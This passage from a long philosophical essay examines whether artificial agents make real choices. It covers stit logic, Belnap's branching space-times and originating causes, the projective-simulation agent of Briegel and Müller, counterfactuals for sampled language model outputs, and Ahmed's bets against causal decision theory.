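1. Let h be the only history through m. Every agent's partition at m then has a single cell, {h}.
2. Suppose that [α]φ is true at m on h. Then φ is true on every history in that cell, so it is true on h.
3. Since h is the only history through m, φ is true on every history through m. So □φ is true.
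4. [dstit α]φ requires □φ to be false. So [dstit α]φ is false, whatever α and φ are.

If determinism is true, the whole tree is a single history, so nobody ever deliberatively sees to anything. The plain operator is useless in that case, because every agent sees to everything that is true.

The proof can't persuade anyone who thinks choice is compatible with determinism, because it follows directly from the definition, which counts something as an alternative only if it lies on another history through the same moment. McCarthy and Hayes counted different alternatives, which they found by feeding signals into a cut output line, and those remain when there is only one history. The proof does show that people who use deliberative stit to describe real agents have taken a side in the free will debate.

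The same reasoning applies to a deterministic program in a world where other events happen by chance. If the robot's code and memory already require it to go left at m, only h₁ and h₂ pass through m, and the robot's single cell contains both. The future is still open because the bridge may or may not hold, but that openness doesn't come from the robot's choice. A physical chance of a memory fault might put a right-hand history back into the tree. But it would be odd to say that the robot sees to the train's going left only because its memory might have failed.

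The definitions don't specify which forks are an agent's choices, so we have to supply the cells ourselves. Wolfl points out that the theory allows even a random process to count as an agent. If we call the bridge an agent, it has two options when it holds or gives way, and on h₂ it deliberatively sees to it that the train crashes. This isn't a mistake by the standards of Belnap, Perloff and Xu, who set out to describe only the causal structure of agency. But real forks alone don't resolve the half of the agency dilemma that concerns chance. A defender also has to explain what happens inside an agent at a fork.

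### Guaranteeing a result and causing it

On history h₂, the robot goes left, the bridge collapses and the train crashes. The robot does not see to it that the train crashes, because going left does not guarantee a crash. But if the robot had gone right, the train would have arrived safely whatever happened to the bridge. The choice is therefore efficacious with respect to the crash, and most people would count it among the causes.

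Conversely, an agent can deliberatively see to it that something happens without its choice being efficacious by itself. Two robots can each apply a brake strong enough to stop the train. If neither does, the train carries on. Both apply their brakes, so each deliberatively sees to it that the train stops. But the train would have stopped even if one of them had done nothing, so neither choice was efficacious by itself.

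Naumov and Tao (2023) draw a similar distinction between two kinds of responsibility. An agent is responsible for seeing to a result if it made the result unavoidable, and counterfactually responsible if it could have prevented it. A robot that takes the left line to disaster is only counterfactually responsible, while each braking robot is responsible only for seeing to the result. Neither kind seems to be the only correct one, because an engineer who wants assurance that a train will stop needs a guarantee, while one investigating a crash will want to know what could have prevented it.

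Trees of histories also leave some counterfactuals without an answer. On h₄, the robot goes right and the bridge collapses with no train on it. Would the train have crashed if the robot had gone left? In a Pearl causal model that treats the state of the bridge as an exogenous variable, it would have, because we hold the collapse fixed and change the switch. In the tree, going left can lead to either h₁ or h₂, and nothing connects the collapse on h₄ with the collapse on h₂. In *Responsibility in NonProbabilistic STIT*, Streit says that stit logics allow some counterfactual reasoning but can't fully encode causal reasoning as structural causal models can. He adds probabilities to stit and finds counterexamples to each non-probabilistic definition of responsibility he discusses. He concludes that such counterexamples can't settle which definition is best.

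### Originating causes

Belnap's own account of causation needs to locate forks more precisely than branching time does. In branching time, a moment covers all of space, so the entire universe divides when a robot sets a switch. Belnap (1992), in *Branching Space-Time*, made forks local by replacing moments with possible point events, each at one place and time. He treated each history as a whole space-time of the kind found in relativity theory. He also postulated that everything has a causal origin. If something happens in one history but not in another, the two histories must divide at an earlier point event that they share. He called such events choice points, even when no agent is involved.

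This helps with the bridge example. Suppose the bridge is 300 kilometres away, and a girder cracks or doesn't crack within a thousandth of a second of the robot's choice. No signal can pass between the two events, even at the speed of light, so the same choice point for the girder belongs to all four histories. The collapses on h₂ and h₄ then begin with the same crack, which gives us some reason to hold it fixed when we ask what would have happened on the left line. Distance also gives a reason for the independence of agents, which is an extra assumption in branching time.

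A transition is an event together with what immediately follows it. It is undetermined if something else could have followed instead. In Belnap (2002), *A theory of causation*, the originating causes of an outcome are undetermined transitions of this kind, which he also calls *causae causantes*. To find them, we look in the outcome's past for the choice points at which it could still have been prevented, and note which way each of them went. The crash on h₂ has two originating causes:

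- The robot goes from being able to set the switch either way to setting it left.
- The girder goes from being able to hold or crack to cracking.

Neither is enough for a crash on its own, but together they are, and neither is redundant. Belnap proved that originating causes in general have this structure. The philosopher J. L. Mackie had named it an INUS condition: an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The larger condition is unnecessary because the same result could come about in other ways, such as a crash caused by a landslide on the right line. So the robot is a cause of the crash even though it didn't see to it.

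The proof assumes that there is no "funny business", Belnap's name for correlations between distant chance events that no signal could explain. For example, two entangled particles may each give either of two results when measured, but only matching results can occur together. If the robot's switch and the girder were linked like this, so that the girder could crack only if the robot went left, distance would no longer guarantee that the agents' options were independent.

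Belnap, Müller and Placek (2021), in *Branching Space-Times*, developed the theory at book length and added objective probabilities for single events. They also offered a version without choice points. A choice point is the last instant at which the robot is undecided. In the version without them, there is no such instant, and each outcome has its own first instant. This makes little difference in branching time, but in branching space-times, choice points make it hard to represent some physically possible space-times, as *New Foundations for Branching Space-Times* explains. *New Foundations* also shows how to translate each version into the other, so the change matters more to physics than to agency.

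According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on it, *Branching Space-Times* accepts that non-trivial causation in its theory "depends on indeterminism", in sharp contrast to other theories. This is a serious problem for artificial agents. If a deterministic chess program wins with a knight move, the move isn't an originating cause of the win, because nothing else could have followed from the machine's state. The originating causes lie further back, perhaps in the opponent's choices or in a programmer's decision years earlier. The program only passes on their influence, which is the worry behind the agency dilemma.

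Yet we can ask which of the program's moves won the game, and answer by replacing each move and playing on. Belnap's account allows this, because he claims to analyse only one of the many senses of causation. That sense is the right one for finding where the world first turned towards an outcome, but it isn't much use to a programmer looking for the mistake that lost a game, since every step the program took was determined.

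### Forks the modeller leaves open

Computer scientists also use trees of possible futures, mainly to check systems in which several programs interact. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) for this purpose in 1997. A model lists the states the system can be in, the moves each agent has in each state, and the state that each combination of moves leads to. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the group of agents A has a strategy (a rule for choosing moves as events unfold) that guarantees φ whatever the other agents do.

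If we treat the bridge as a second agent that can hold or collapse, we get:

- ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ (the train eventually arrives safely) is true, because the robot can set the switch to the right.
- ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ (the train eventually crashes) is false, because the bridge may hold.
- ⟨⟨robot, bridge⟩⟩ (the train eventually crashes) is true.

All three describe what agents can achieve, so their truth values at the start are the same whichever way the robot then sets the switch. Stit formulas describe what the robot achieves by the choice it makes.

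The forks in such a model may reflect what is unknown or left unspecified rather than physical indeterminism. An engineer might list "left" and "right" as moves before anyone has written the code that selects one, or leave out existing code so that the results apply to any program. The bridge may have two moves only because nobody has measured the river. Suppose the engineer adds a deterministic program that always sets the switch to the right, so the robot has only one move. The robot can still guarantee a safe arrival in ATL, which doesn't require that the result could have failed. But the empty group can now guarantee it too, since the train arrives safely whatever anyone does. In the corresponding stit model, the robot no longer deliberatively sees to the safe arrival.

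As in a causal model, adding the robot's code to the model leaves only one option open, but it changes nothing about a machine that was already running that code. Someone who thinks choices are real forks in time will say that such a machine never had a choice and that the first model, which left out the code, was incomplete. That seems right if the question is what was physically possible. But the engineer was not wrong to leave out the code, because she needed a result that would hold whichever program the robot ran.

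Belnap's stit logic can likewise be used without accepting his view of the world. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), which applies the logic to self-driving cars, notes that we can regard a branching-time model as the result of running a non-deterministic automaton that represents all the agents. Such an automaton may be non-deterministic simply because its designer left something unspecified.

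Recent applications to AI mostly concern duties and responsibility. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) includes a "sees to it that" (stit) operator in a machine-checked formalisation of duties under the Act. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) draws on stit and a probabilistic form of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL).

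*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies stit to agents that learn from rewards. Engineers usually describe such an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state and the reward for every action in every state. The paper uses a translation from these processes into stit models, where the agent's obligations can be stated and checked. An action is optimal in the stit model exactly when it comes from an action with the highest expected long-run reward in the original process. This makes it possible to improve the agent's policy, its rule for selecting actions, while taking its obligations into account.

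The options in these stit models come from the list of actions in the decision process, which is the same whatever policy the agent follows. If training ends with a deterministic policy, the agent will take only one action in each state, though the list still contains the others. The forks therefore show what the agent would have done under a different policy, which is what someone choosing a policy needs to know, but they don't show that the trained agent could physically have done anything else.

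## Choice as a chance process inside the agent

A tree of histories shows where the world can go more than one way, but not what happens inside an agent at such a point. In *A Chance for Attributable Agency*, Briegel and Müller (2015) try to explain this with a design for an artificial agent. Briegel is a physicist who works on learning agents, and Müller is the philosopher who developed branching space-times with Belnap. Nearly every step of their agent's thinking involves chance, but they argue that its actions can still be its own.

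They think physics has shown that our world isn't deterministic, so they ask how agency could work in a world like that. They don't set out to refute compatibilism, though they know of no successful reply to the consequence argument. Chance is often useful, as they point out. Cells make proteins reliably out of molecules that drift at random, and an animal that flees in an unpredictable direction is harder to catch. These examples show that an agent can gain by using chance, but not that the direction the animal took was up to the animal.

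### A random walk through memory

The design, called projective simulation, comes from *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2011). The agent's memory is a network of clips, which are fragments of remembered experience, such as a sight or a movement. When the agent senses something, the matching clip becomes active. That clip activates one of its neighbours at random, the neighbour does the same, and the walk continues until it reaches a clip that triggers a movement.

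In their test game, a robot guards a row of doors. An attacker stands at the robot's door, shows it an arrow pointing left or right, disappears, and comes back at the next door on one side. The robot has to guess which side, and at first it has no idea what the arrows mean. Its memory has a clip for each arrow and a clip for each movement. The connection from arrow s to movement a has a weight h(s, a), which starts at 1, and the probability of going from s to a is that weight's share of the total:

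p(a | s) = h(s, a) / Σₐ′ h(s, a′)

After each round, the weights change by the rule

new h(s, a) = h(s, a) − γ × [h(s, a) − 1] + λ

Here λ is the reward, which is zero if the guess was wrong. The rule adds it only to the connection the robot has just used. The forgetting rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly every weight returns towards 1.

Suppose the robot sees the left arrow for the first time. Both weights are 1, so it goes left or right with probability 0.5. It goes left, blocks the attacker and earns a reward of 1. Forgetting has no effect yet, because both weights are still 1. The weight for left rises to 2 and the weight for right stays at 1, so the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. If γ is 0.02 and the robot succeeds in the same way again, the weight for left becomes 2 − 0.02 + 1 = 2.98, and the probability of going left rises to about 75%.

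A robot that never forgets comes closer and closer to always making the right move. In the simulations, the arrows swapped meanings after 250 rounds. Robots that forgot faster adapted sooner but were less reliable before the swap.

In a more elaborate version, the robot can reconsider. Each connection has a tag that records whether it earned a reward last time. If the walk reaches a movement without a good tag, the robot goes back to the arrow and tries again, up to a limit of R tries. Once the right connection has a good tag, the chance of making the right move is 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ. With p = 2/3 and two tries, that is 8/9. The robot generates a movement by chance, then uses its record of past rewards to accept or reject it. In the basic version, the robot makes the first movement it reaches. McCarthy would presumably not count this as choosing, since the robot doesn't compare consequences.

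The walk can also create new clips or vary old ones at random, as *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011) describes. The agent may then act on an episode that never happened. This gives it options nobody listed in advance, although the rules for combining clips still limit what it can create.

In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (Sanchis, 2018), chance enters after the agent has made a predictable choice, such as walking because the sun is out. A switch may then trigger a random choice between walking, cycling, driving and staying put. The weather and the agent's past don't affect this random choice, so it can only interrupt what the agent had reason to do. Briegel and Müller agree that chance acting directly on movement makes an agent erratic, so they put it in the memory.

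### Three answers to the replay argument

Suppose the guard robot has earned one reward for going left, sees the left arrow again and goes left. In van Inwagen's replays of this moment, the robot would go left about two-thirds of the time, so its move looks like the result of a biased coin toss.

Briegel and Müller's main answer is that this description leaves out the agent. The robot has a structured memory, and the two-thirds probability comes from its earlier actions and their outcomes, whereas a coin's bias doesn't come from the results of its earlier tosses. If the robot had learned different lessons, it would have had different odds. This seems a good reply to anyone who thinks that an undetermined act can have nothing to do with the agent.

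They also deny that the robot does anything like tossing a single coin. We can multiply the probabilities along each path through the memory and add up the paths, but the resulting number only summarises a process with many steps. An example shows that this matters. Suppose that the left arrow leads to one of two intermediate clips, A and B, each with a weight of 1. From A, the weights are 4 for left and 1 for right. From B, they are 2 for left and 3 for right. The overall probability of going left is

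0.5 × 4/5 + 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.6

Now the robot goes left and earns a reward, which adds 1 to each weight on the path it took. If it went through A, its probability of going left next time is 2/3 × 5/6 + 1/3 × 2/5, or about 0.69. If it went through B, the probability is 1/3 × 4/5 + 2/3 × 3/6, which is still 0.6. The same move and reward therefore leave the robot with different dispositions, depending on its path. A robot that stored only the number 0.6 and made one draw would not have this difference, so the inner walk differs from a single coin toss at least in its effect on later choices.

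Their third answer is that replays aren't well defined for real agents, which constantly interact with their surroundings. In one replay, a cosmic ray might hit the agent and change its probabilities. This answer is less convincing for artificial agents than for people. An engineer can save the robot's memory, shield the robot, and run the same moment a thousand times, and the proportion of left turns would settle near two-thirds.

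### Why this move and not the other

None of these answers explains why the robot went left on this occasion instead of right. This is the central problem in the contrastive form of the luck objection. According to this objection, if an agent did one thing but could have done another with everything beforehand exactly the same, then nothing beforehand explains why it did one rather than the other. The choice between them was a matter of luck, so it wasn't up to the agent.

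Suppose the robot sees the left arrow and goes right. Its history explains why the probability of going right was 1/3. But exactly the same history would have preceded a left turn, so it can't explain why the robot turned right rather than left. Van Inwagen's Jane had one pulse of current coming to one fork, whereas the robot's walk comes to a series of forks. The extra steps don't help, because the same question arises at each step where the walk could have gone elsewhere.

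Briegel and Müller accept that no contrastive explanation of the steps is available, and add that quoting a probability doesn't provide one. They set the luck objection aside because it concerns conscious action for reasons, which is far more complex than the basic agency they want to defend. They do suggest in a note that an act can have an explanation without having a contrastive one. If someone who likes both vanilla and chocolate ice cream takes the vanilla, nothing explains why they took it rather than the chocolate, but liking vanilla gave them a reason to take it.

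This is reasonable for ice cream, because both options have something in their favour, but it doesn't fit the robot's wrong turn. Going right after a left arrow has never earned a reward, and its weight of 1 is just the starting value the designers chose. Occasional wrong turns may help the robot notice when the arrows change meaning, which would explain why it sometimes goes right, but not why it went right this time.

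The objection may be too demanding. If an act belongs to an agent only when something settles beforehand what the agent will do, then no undetermined act could belong to anyone, and the objection is circular. A fairer conclusion is that the robot's history makes the process its own without giving it control over how the process turns out. Learning does increase control, but by making the probabilities more extreme, so the agent's acts are least open where it has learned the most. Briegel and Müller accept that a well-trained agent may end up with only one possible response to a situation, but say that we still have to understand that response through a past in which there was room for chance.

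### Whether the chance has to be real

A computer usually gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure whose output looks random. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 1, it produces 8, 11, 10, 5 and 12. Dividing these by 16 gives 0.5, 0.69, 0.63, 0.31 and 0.75. If the robot goes left whenever the result is below 2/3, it goes left, right, left, left, right. Anyone who starts the generator from 1 will get the same turns.

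Briegel and Müller concede that an agent with a pseudo-random generator would behave much the same in most situations, and they offer this to compatibilists as a way agency might make sense in a deterministic world. But they argue that knowing about the generator wouldn't help us understand the agent, because the walk through memory, with its changing probabilities, explains the agent's development. The arithmetic that produces the numbers is only accidentally connected with that process.

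This defence proves too much, because if the generator doesn't matter to our understanding of the agent, replacing it with a quantum device wouldn't matter either. Two guard robots could have the same memories and learn in the same way, one using numbers from radioactive decay and the other using numbers computed by arithmetic. The main answer to the replay argument applies fully to both, because each robot's odds come from its own past. The concession also fits badly with another of Briegel and Müller's claims, that an agent could hardly achieve this kind of flexibility in a deterministic setting.

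Real chance does make some difference. In Belnap's terms, only the robot with the quantum device comes to a fork in the world's history when it draws a number. Real chance is also safer against an opponent who might work out the generator, and Briegel and Müller mention that several encryption systems using pseudo-random numbers have been broken. But the device adds only physical openness. The memory connects the act to the agent, and the deterministic robot has that too.

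Their argument can survive this if its aim is modest. They want to show that libertarianism is coherent, which requires only that chance doesn't destroy agency. To show that agency needs real chance, they would have to rely on the consequence argument.

### Language models that sample

Large language models are a more familiar case of chance inside an artificial agent. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score. A program called a sampler turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token at random, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a token is

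P(token) = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose a language model controls a delivery robot and must write "left" or "right" at a fork. The score for "left" is ln 3, about 1.10, and for "right" it is 0. Since e^(ln 3) is 3 and e⁰ is 1, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) independently separated the fixed part of this process from the random part. Both use the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Each random number is −ln(−ln V), where V is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Numbers produced this way follow the Gumbel distribution.

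| | "Left": score + noise | "Right": score + noise | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1.10 + 0.20 = 1.30 | 0 + 0.90 = 0.90 | left |
| Run 2 | 1.10 − 0.30 = 0.80 | 0 + 1.50 = 1.50 | right |

"Right" wins only when its noise exceeds the noise for "left" by more than 1.10. To see that this happens a quarter of the time, let a and b be the scores for "left" and "right". A Gumbel number is below x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ). So the total for "left" has density e^(a−x) × exp(−e^(a−x)) at x, and the total for "right" is below x with probability exp(−e^(b−x)). Multiplying these and integrating over x gives

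P(left) = ∫ e^(a−x) × exp(−e⁻ˣ(eᵃ + eᵇ)) dx = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

If a model of the robot includes both the scores and the noise, the output is determined. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that all the randomness in the text comes from the noise. If the model leaves out the noise, both turns are possible in the model, but usually only one is physically possible, because the noise normally comes from a pseudo-random generator. Chatzi and colleagues store the generator's state at each token instead of the noise, and the program recomputes the noise from that state.

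Engineers can also adjust this openness with a setting called the temperature, which divides every score before the noise is added. At a temperature of 0.5, the score for "left" doubles to ln 9 and its probability rises to 90%. As the temperature approaches zero, the robot always goes left. The robot's information and original scores don't change. Lowering the temperature makes its choice follow those scores more closely, so it would be strange to say that the choice is then less the robot's own.

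### What the same noise would have produced

If we record the random noise a language model uses to choose its words, we can ask what it would have written with the same noise if something else had been different. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for an enchanted island and loses everything. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and generated the rest again. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the recorded noise, it stayed the same for much longer, but it ended happily, with Maeve and her lost love reunited. The choice of name therefore affected the ending.

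Such answers depend on how the sampler works as well as on the probabilities, although with two options the probabilities nearly settle them. Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models*, show that Gumbel noise then amounts to a single random number between 0 and 1. Our robot goes left if the number is below 0.75. Suppose it went left, and we ask what it would have done if heavier traffic had lowered that probability to 0.6. We know only that its number was below 0.75, and it would still have gone left if the number was also below 0.6, which has probability 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. This is the only possible answer if we assume that raising the probability of a direction never makes the robot switch away from it.

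Suppose that the robot has three options, to go left, go right or stop, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and it goes right. Whether it would still have gone right if the probabilities had been 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 can depend on the sampler. One common sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 into a segment for each option and draws a number to select one.

| Sampler | Chance that it would still have gone right |
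|---|---|
| Segments in the order left, right, stop | 0% |
| Segments in the order right, left, stop | 100% |
| Gumbel-max | 80% |

Each sampler gives the options the same probabilities as the other two do, both before and after the change. We therefore couldn't identify the robot's sampler from any record of its turns, though we could from its code. Sinnott and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. When they used noise suited to unordered categories for outcomes with a natural order, their counterfactual errors roughly tripled, and more data didn't help.

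Chatzi and colleagues prefer Gumbel noise because it tends to keep the original token unless the change favours another one. But the same token can stand for a different act in the new situation. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Replaying the noise makes "2" more likely again, so the cautious agent becomes more likely to act recklessly. The paper's method instead classifies the original act as cautious and makes the cautious options more likely in the new situation. This seems closer to what we mean when we ask what an agent would have done. The example also shows that the noise has little to do with the agent's reasons, because it favours a token regardless of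 what the token means.

In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) also model the consequences of the agent's choice. A person tells a language model how to set up a mobile phone mast, the language model chooses the settings, and the network responds. In their causal model, the settings depend on the instruction and the sampler's noise, and the response depends on the settings and on noise in the network. They record the sampler's noise but have to estimate the network's noise from what happened. In tests on a simulated network, they estimated how it would have performed under a different instruction. Their average error for data speed was 0.15, compared with 0.28 when they reran everything with new noise. If we leave the sampler's noise out of this model, the agent's choice is undetermined, and changing the settings still changes what the network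 does.

### Whether a sampled act belongs to the model

Briegel and Müller's main answer is harder to apply to a language model. Training shapes the model's scores, as rewards shape the guard robot's weights, but every copy of the model shares that training. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argue that an agent needs a history of its own. Its actions must depend on what it has itself learned and done, and they must in turn change what it can do later and what goals it forms. They concluded that the language models of the time weren't agents. However, they thought the characters in a simulated town, each run by a language model with a written memory of its own past, could count as agents within the simulation.

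A language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts resembles projective simulation in that each token it samples changes the probabilities of the next, so chance affects its reasoning as well as its final output. But if nothing stores that text, the effect disappears when the task ends, whereas the guard robot's rewards change what it does the next time it sees an arrow. A language model that kept a record of its acts and consulted it later would come closer to having a history of its own, whether its randomness was computed or came from radioactive decay.

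## Whether the past and the laws can be held fixed while the choice varies

Replaying a language model with its recorded noise holds one part of the past fixed while something else changes. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) holds much more fixed when it compares its options, namely everything it can't affect, which seems to include the distant past and the laws of nature. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together determine what the agent does, so its act can't vary while both are held exactly fixed.

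In most decisions, it makes no practical difference whether we imagine the past or the laws as having been different. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella doesn't care how particles were arranged ten million years ago, so we can imagine either a slightly different arrangement or a slightly broken law. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised cases where the difference does matter, because the agent is betting money on the past or the laws themselves.

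### A bet on what the past determined

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed describes an agent who must take one of two bets on a proposition P. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and the actual laws of nature together determine that the agent now takes Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

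The agent is certain that determinism is true and that nothing it does can affect P. Let q be its credence in P. Since its choice makes no difference to P, CDT uses q for both bets:

- Bet 1: 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1
- Bet 2: q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever q is. But if the agent takes Bet 1, the past must have determined that it would, so P is false and it loses $1. If it takes Bet 2, P is true and it wins $1. The agent can work this out in advance, and so can a bookmaker, who could take a dollar from any follower of CDT every time they agreed to play. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* compares taking Bet 1 to betting that one is not taking that very bet.

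Suppose a deterministic program runs from a file saved last night, and P now means that this file, given the input the program is about to receive, outputs "Bet 2". The program can't change what was in the file last night, so CDT again favours Bet 1 by $9. But the program's choice is whatever that file outputs on that input, so if the hardware works, P is true only if the program takes Bet 2. Over a thousand such runs, a program that takes Bet 2 will win a dollar every time, while one that takes Bet 1 will lose a dollar every time.

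The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is never wrong. Ahmed gives two reasons for thinking that the bet is a better test of CDT. First, many thoughtful people would take both boxes even against an infallible predictor, but everyone he asked about the bet, including the causal decision theorists, preferred Bet 2. Second, many sane people believe that their choices are both free and determined, but hardly any believe in an infallible predictor. The second reason is weaker for programs, because a predictor needs only a copy of the code. Causal decision theorists therefore have to explain why a program should take both boxes against someone who has run its code but refuse Bet 1 when the bet is about the same code.

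### Small miracles

The $9 advantage depends on how we work out what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Most causal decision theorists follow David Lewis, who considered the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the agent makes the other choice. On his account, these worlds match ours perfectly until shortly before the choice. A "small miracle" then occurs, which is a violation of our laws just big enough to change the choice, such as one extra neuron firing. After that, everything follows our laws again.

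The account suits ordinary cases. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara borrows an example in which Fred stands at the edge of a high roof and then steps back. If Fred had jumped, he would have died. A friend might object that Fred isn't suicidal, so he would have jumped only if there had been a net, and would have lived. Lewis called this second kind of reasoning "backtracking" and set it aside because it doesn't tell us what jumping would have caused.

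Suppose the agent takes Bet 2, so P is true. If it had taken Bet 1, a neuron would have misfired a moment earlier, but the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, would have been the same. P depends only on that state and on what follows from it under the actual laws, so P would still have been true and the agent would have won $10. In the program's case, a bit that flips while the processor is running could serve as the miracle. Last night's file would still contain "Bet 2", but the program would output "Bet 1" and win $10.

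Causal decision theorists can insist that these counterfactuals are true, but Ahmed objects to using them to make decisions. Among the worlds that Lewis's account picks out, Bet 1 wins only in those that contain a miracle. Taking Bet 1 is therefore like staking $1, at ten to one, on the laws of nature breaking within the next five minutes. Taking Bet 2 is like staking $10 on the laws holding, which the agent is certain they will do.

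### Why both cannot stay fixed

A stubborn causal decision theorist could take Bet 1 and accept the loss. Elga (2021) shows in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that this isn't enough, using two cases adapted from Ahmed. In both, D is the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold. The agent has a credence above one half in D and is sure that it can't affect D or the distant past.

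- **Betting on the laws.** The agent affirms D by raising its hand and denies D by not raising it. It only wants to be right.
- **Betting on the past.** H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, entails that the agent raises its hand. The agent gets a large prize if H is true, and a small bonus if it doesn't raise its hand.

In the first case, it seems obvious that the agent should raise its hand. In the second, the usual argument for taking both boxes applies. H is already true or false, and either way the agent is better off with the bonus, so it should not raise its hand.

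Allowing small miracles gives the wrong answer in the first case. If D is true and the agent affirms it, denying it would have taken a miracle, which would have made D false and the denial correct. Suppose instead that the agent denies D but would have been right to affirm it. In the nearest world where it affirms D, D is true and the past is the same as ours, so that past and D together lead to affirming. Since the agent actually has that past but denied D, D must be false, and the denial was correct. Denying D therefore wins whenever affirming it would, so CDT allows a physicist who is almost certain of a deterministic theory to deny it.

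Elga proves that we can't escape by replacing small miracles with some other kind of supposition. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and the main versions of CDT all value an option by averaging over what might happen on the supposition that the agent takes it. They differ in how they understand the supposition. Whatever they choose, the probabilities must have this form:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | neither |
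|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose the agent raises its hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose it does not | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros follow from the definition of H. If D is true and the agent raises its hand, then the state of the world in 1900 and D entailed that it would, so H is true. If D is true and the agent doesn't raise its hand, H is false.

For raising to be better in the first case, a must be greater than d + f. For not raising to be better in the second, however large the prize and however small the bonus, a + b must be no greater than d. Together these give

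a ≤ a + b ≤ d ≤ d + f < a

which is impossible.

Elga also proves that no supposition can leave the agent's credences in both H and D unchanged. On the supposition that the agent raises its hand, D is true only if H is, so H is at least as likely as D. On the supposition that it doesn't, H and D can't both be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. If neither probability changes between the two suppositions, D's probability is at most one half, which contradicts our assumption that it is higher.

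### Changing the past instead of the laws

The philosopher Cian Dorr thinks we should keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. As McNamara explains, Dorr's nearest possible worlds obey our laws throughout and match our history on the large scale, but differ in microscopic detail all the way back. Dorr's example is Frank, who has devoted his career to defending a true deterministic law. If we allowed small violations of the laws instead, we would have to say that if somebody had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and his whole career a mistake. That is much more absurd than saying that a few atoms would have been in different places long ago.

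On Dorr's account of counterfactuals, the agent affirms the laws it believes in. It also takes Bet 2, because if it had taken Bet 1, the world would have been different in 10 million BC and P would have been false. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, notes that causal decision theory then gives the answers Ahmed wants. Ahmed objects that such a theory relies on non-causal dependence.

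A more serious problem is that we can reverse the bet. P combines the actual laws with whatever the past would have been. Kment replaces it with a proposition that combines the actual past with whatever the laws would have been, and keeps the same prizes. If the laws wouldn't have changed, neither would the truth of this proposition, so Bet 1 is again better by $9 and again certain to lose. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, make a similar point about a historian of the universe who is convinced of determinism and almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state. On Dorr's view, if the historian had denied that the universe was ever in that state, it never would have been, so CDT permits the denial.

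Dorr's view probably doesn't help the program with the saved file either. A file on a disk is part of large-scale history, so the nearest lawful world in which the program outputs "Bet 1" may be one where the same file runs but a stray particle flips a bit. In that world the program wins $10, so Bet 1 looks best again. Dorr's view fits Ahmed's original bet because that bet is about the exact state of the whole world, which nobody has a record of.

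One could also claim that the choice affects the past or the laws. Menzies and Price's account of causation starts from what a free agent can bring about, and it implies that taking Bet 2 is a cause of the ancient state that determined it. Ahmed replies that every human action would then be a cause of all its own determining causes, and he doubts that such a theory is about causation at all. Elga mentions that Adam Bales has some sympathy for the parallel claim about laws, on the view that laws only summarise what happens. This claim is easier to believe, because a summary depends on what it summarises, but it would still give an agent the remarkable power to change a law of physics by raising a hand.

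### Letting the decision settle what stays fixed

McNamara argues that what we hold fixed depends on context, as it did when Fred's friend brought up the net. In any decision, some question is salient, and its answer must be the same in the nearest worlds as in the actual world. The choice must also be unable to causally affect any of the possible answers. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so the agent takes both boxes. When the agent bets on the laws, the question is whether they hold, so the agent affirms them.

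When an agent bets on the past, we can't hold both the past and the laws fixed while we vary its choice. McNamara holds neither fixed, which allows every way of ranking worlds by similarity. Averaging over all the rankings gives each option the same value as in evidential decision theory (EDT), so the agent takes Bet 2.

This agrees with most people's judgment about both of Ahmed's cases and with the causal decision theorist's judgment about Newcomb's problem. A critic might say that Newcomb's problem also raises the question of whether the predictor was right. McNamara can answer that whether the predictor was right depends causally on how many boxes the agent takes, whereas his theory treats the laws as independent of the choice.

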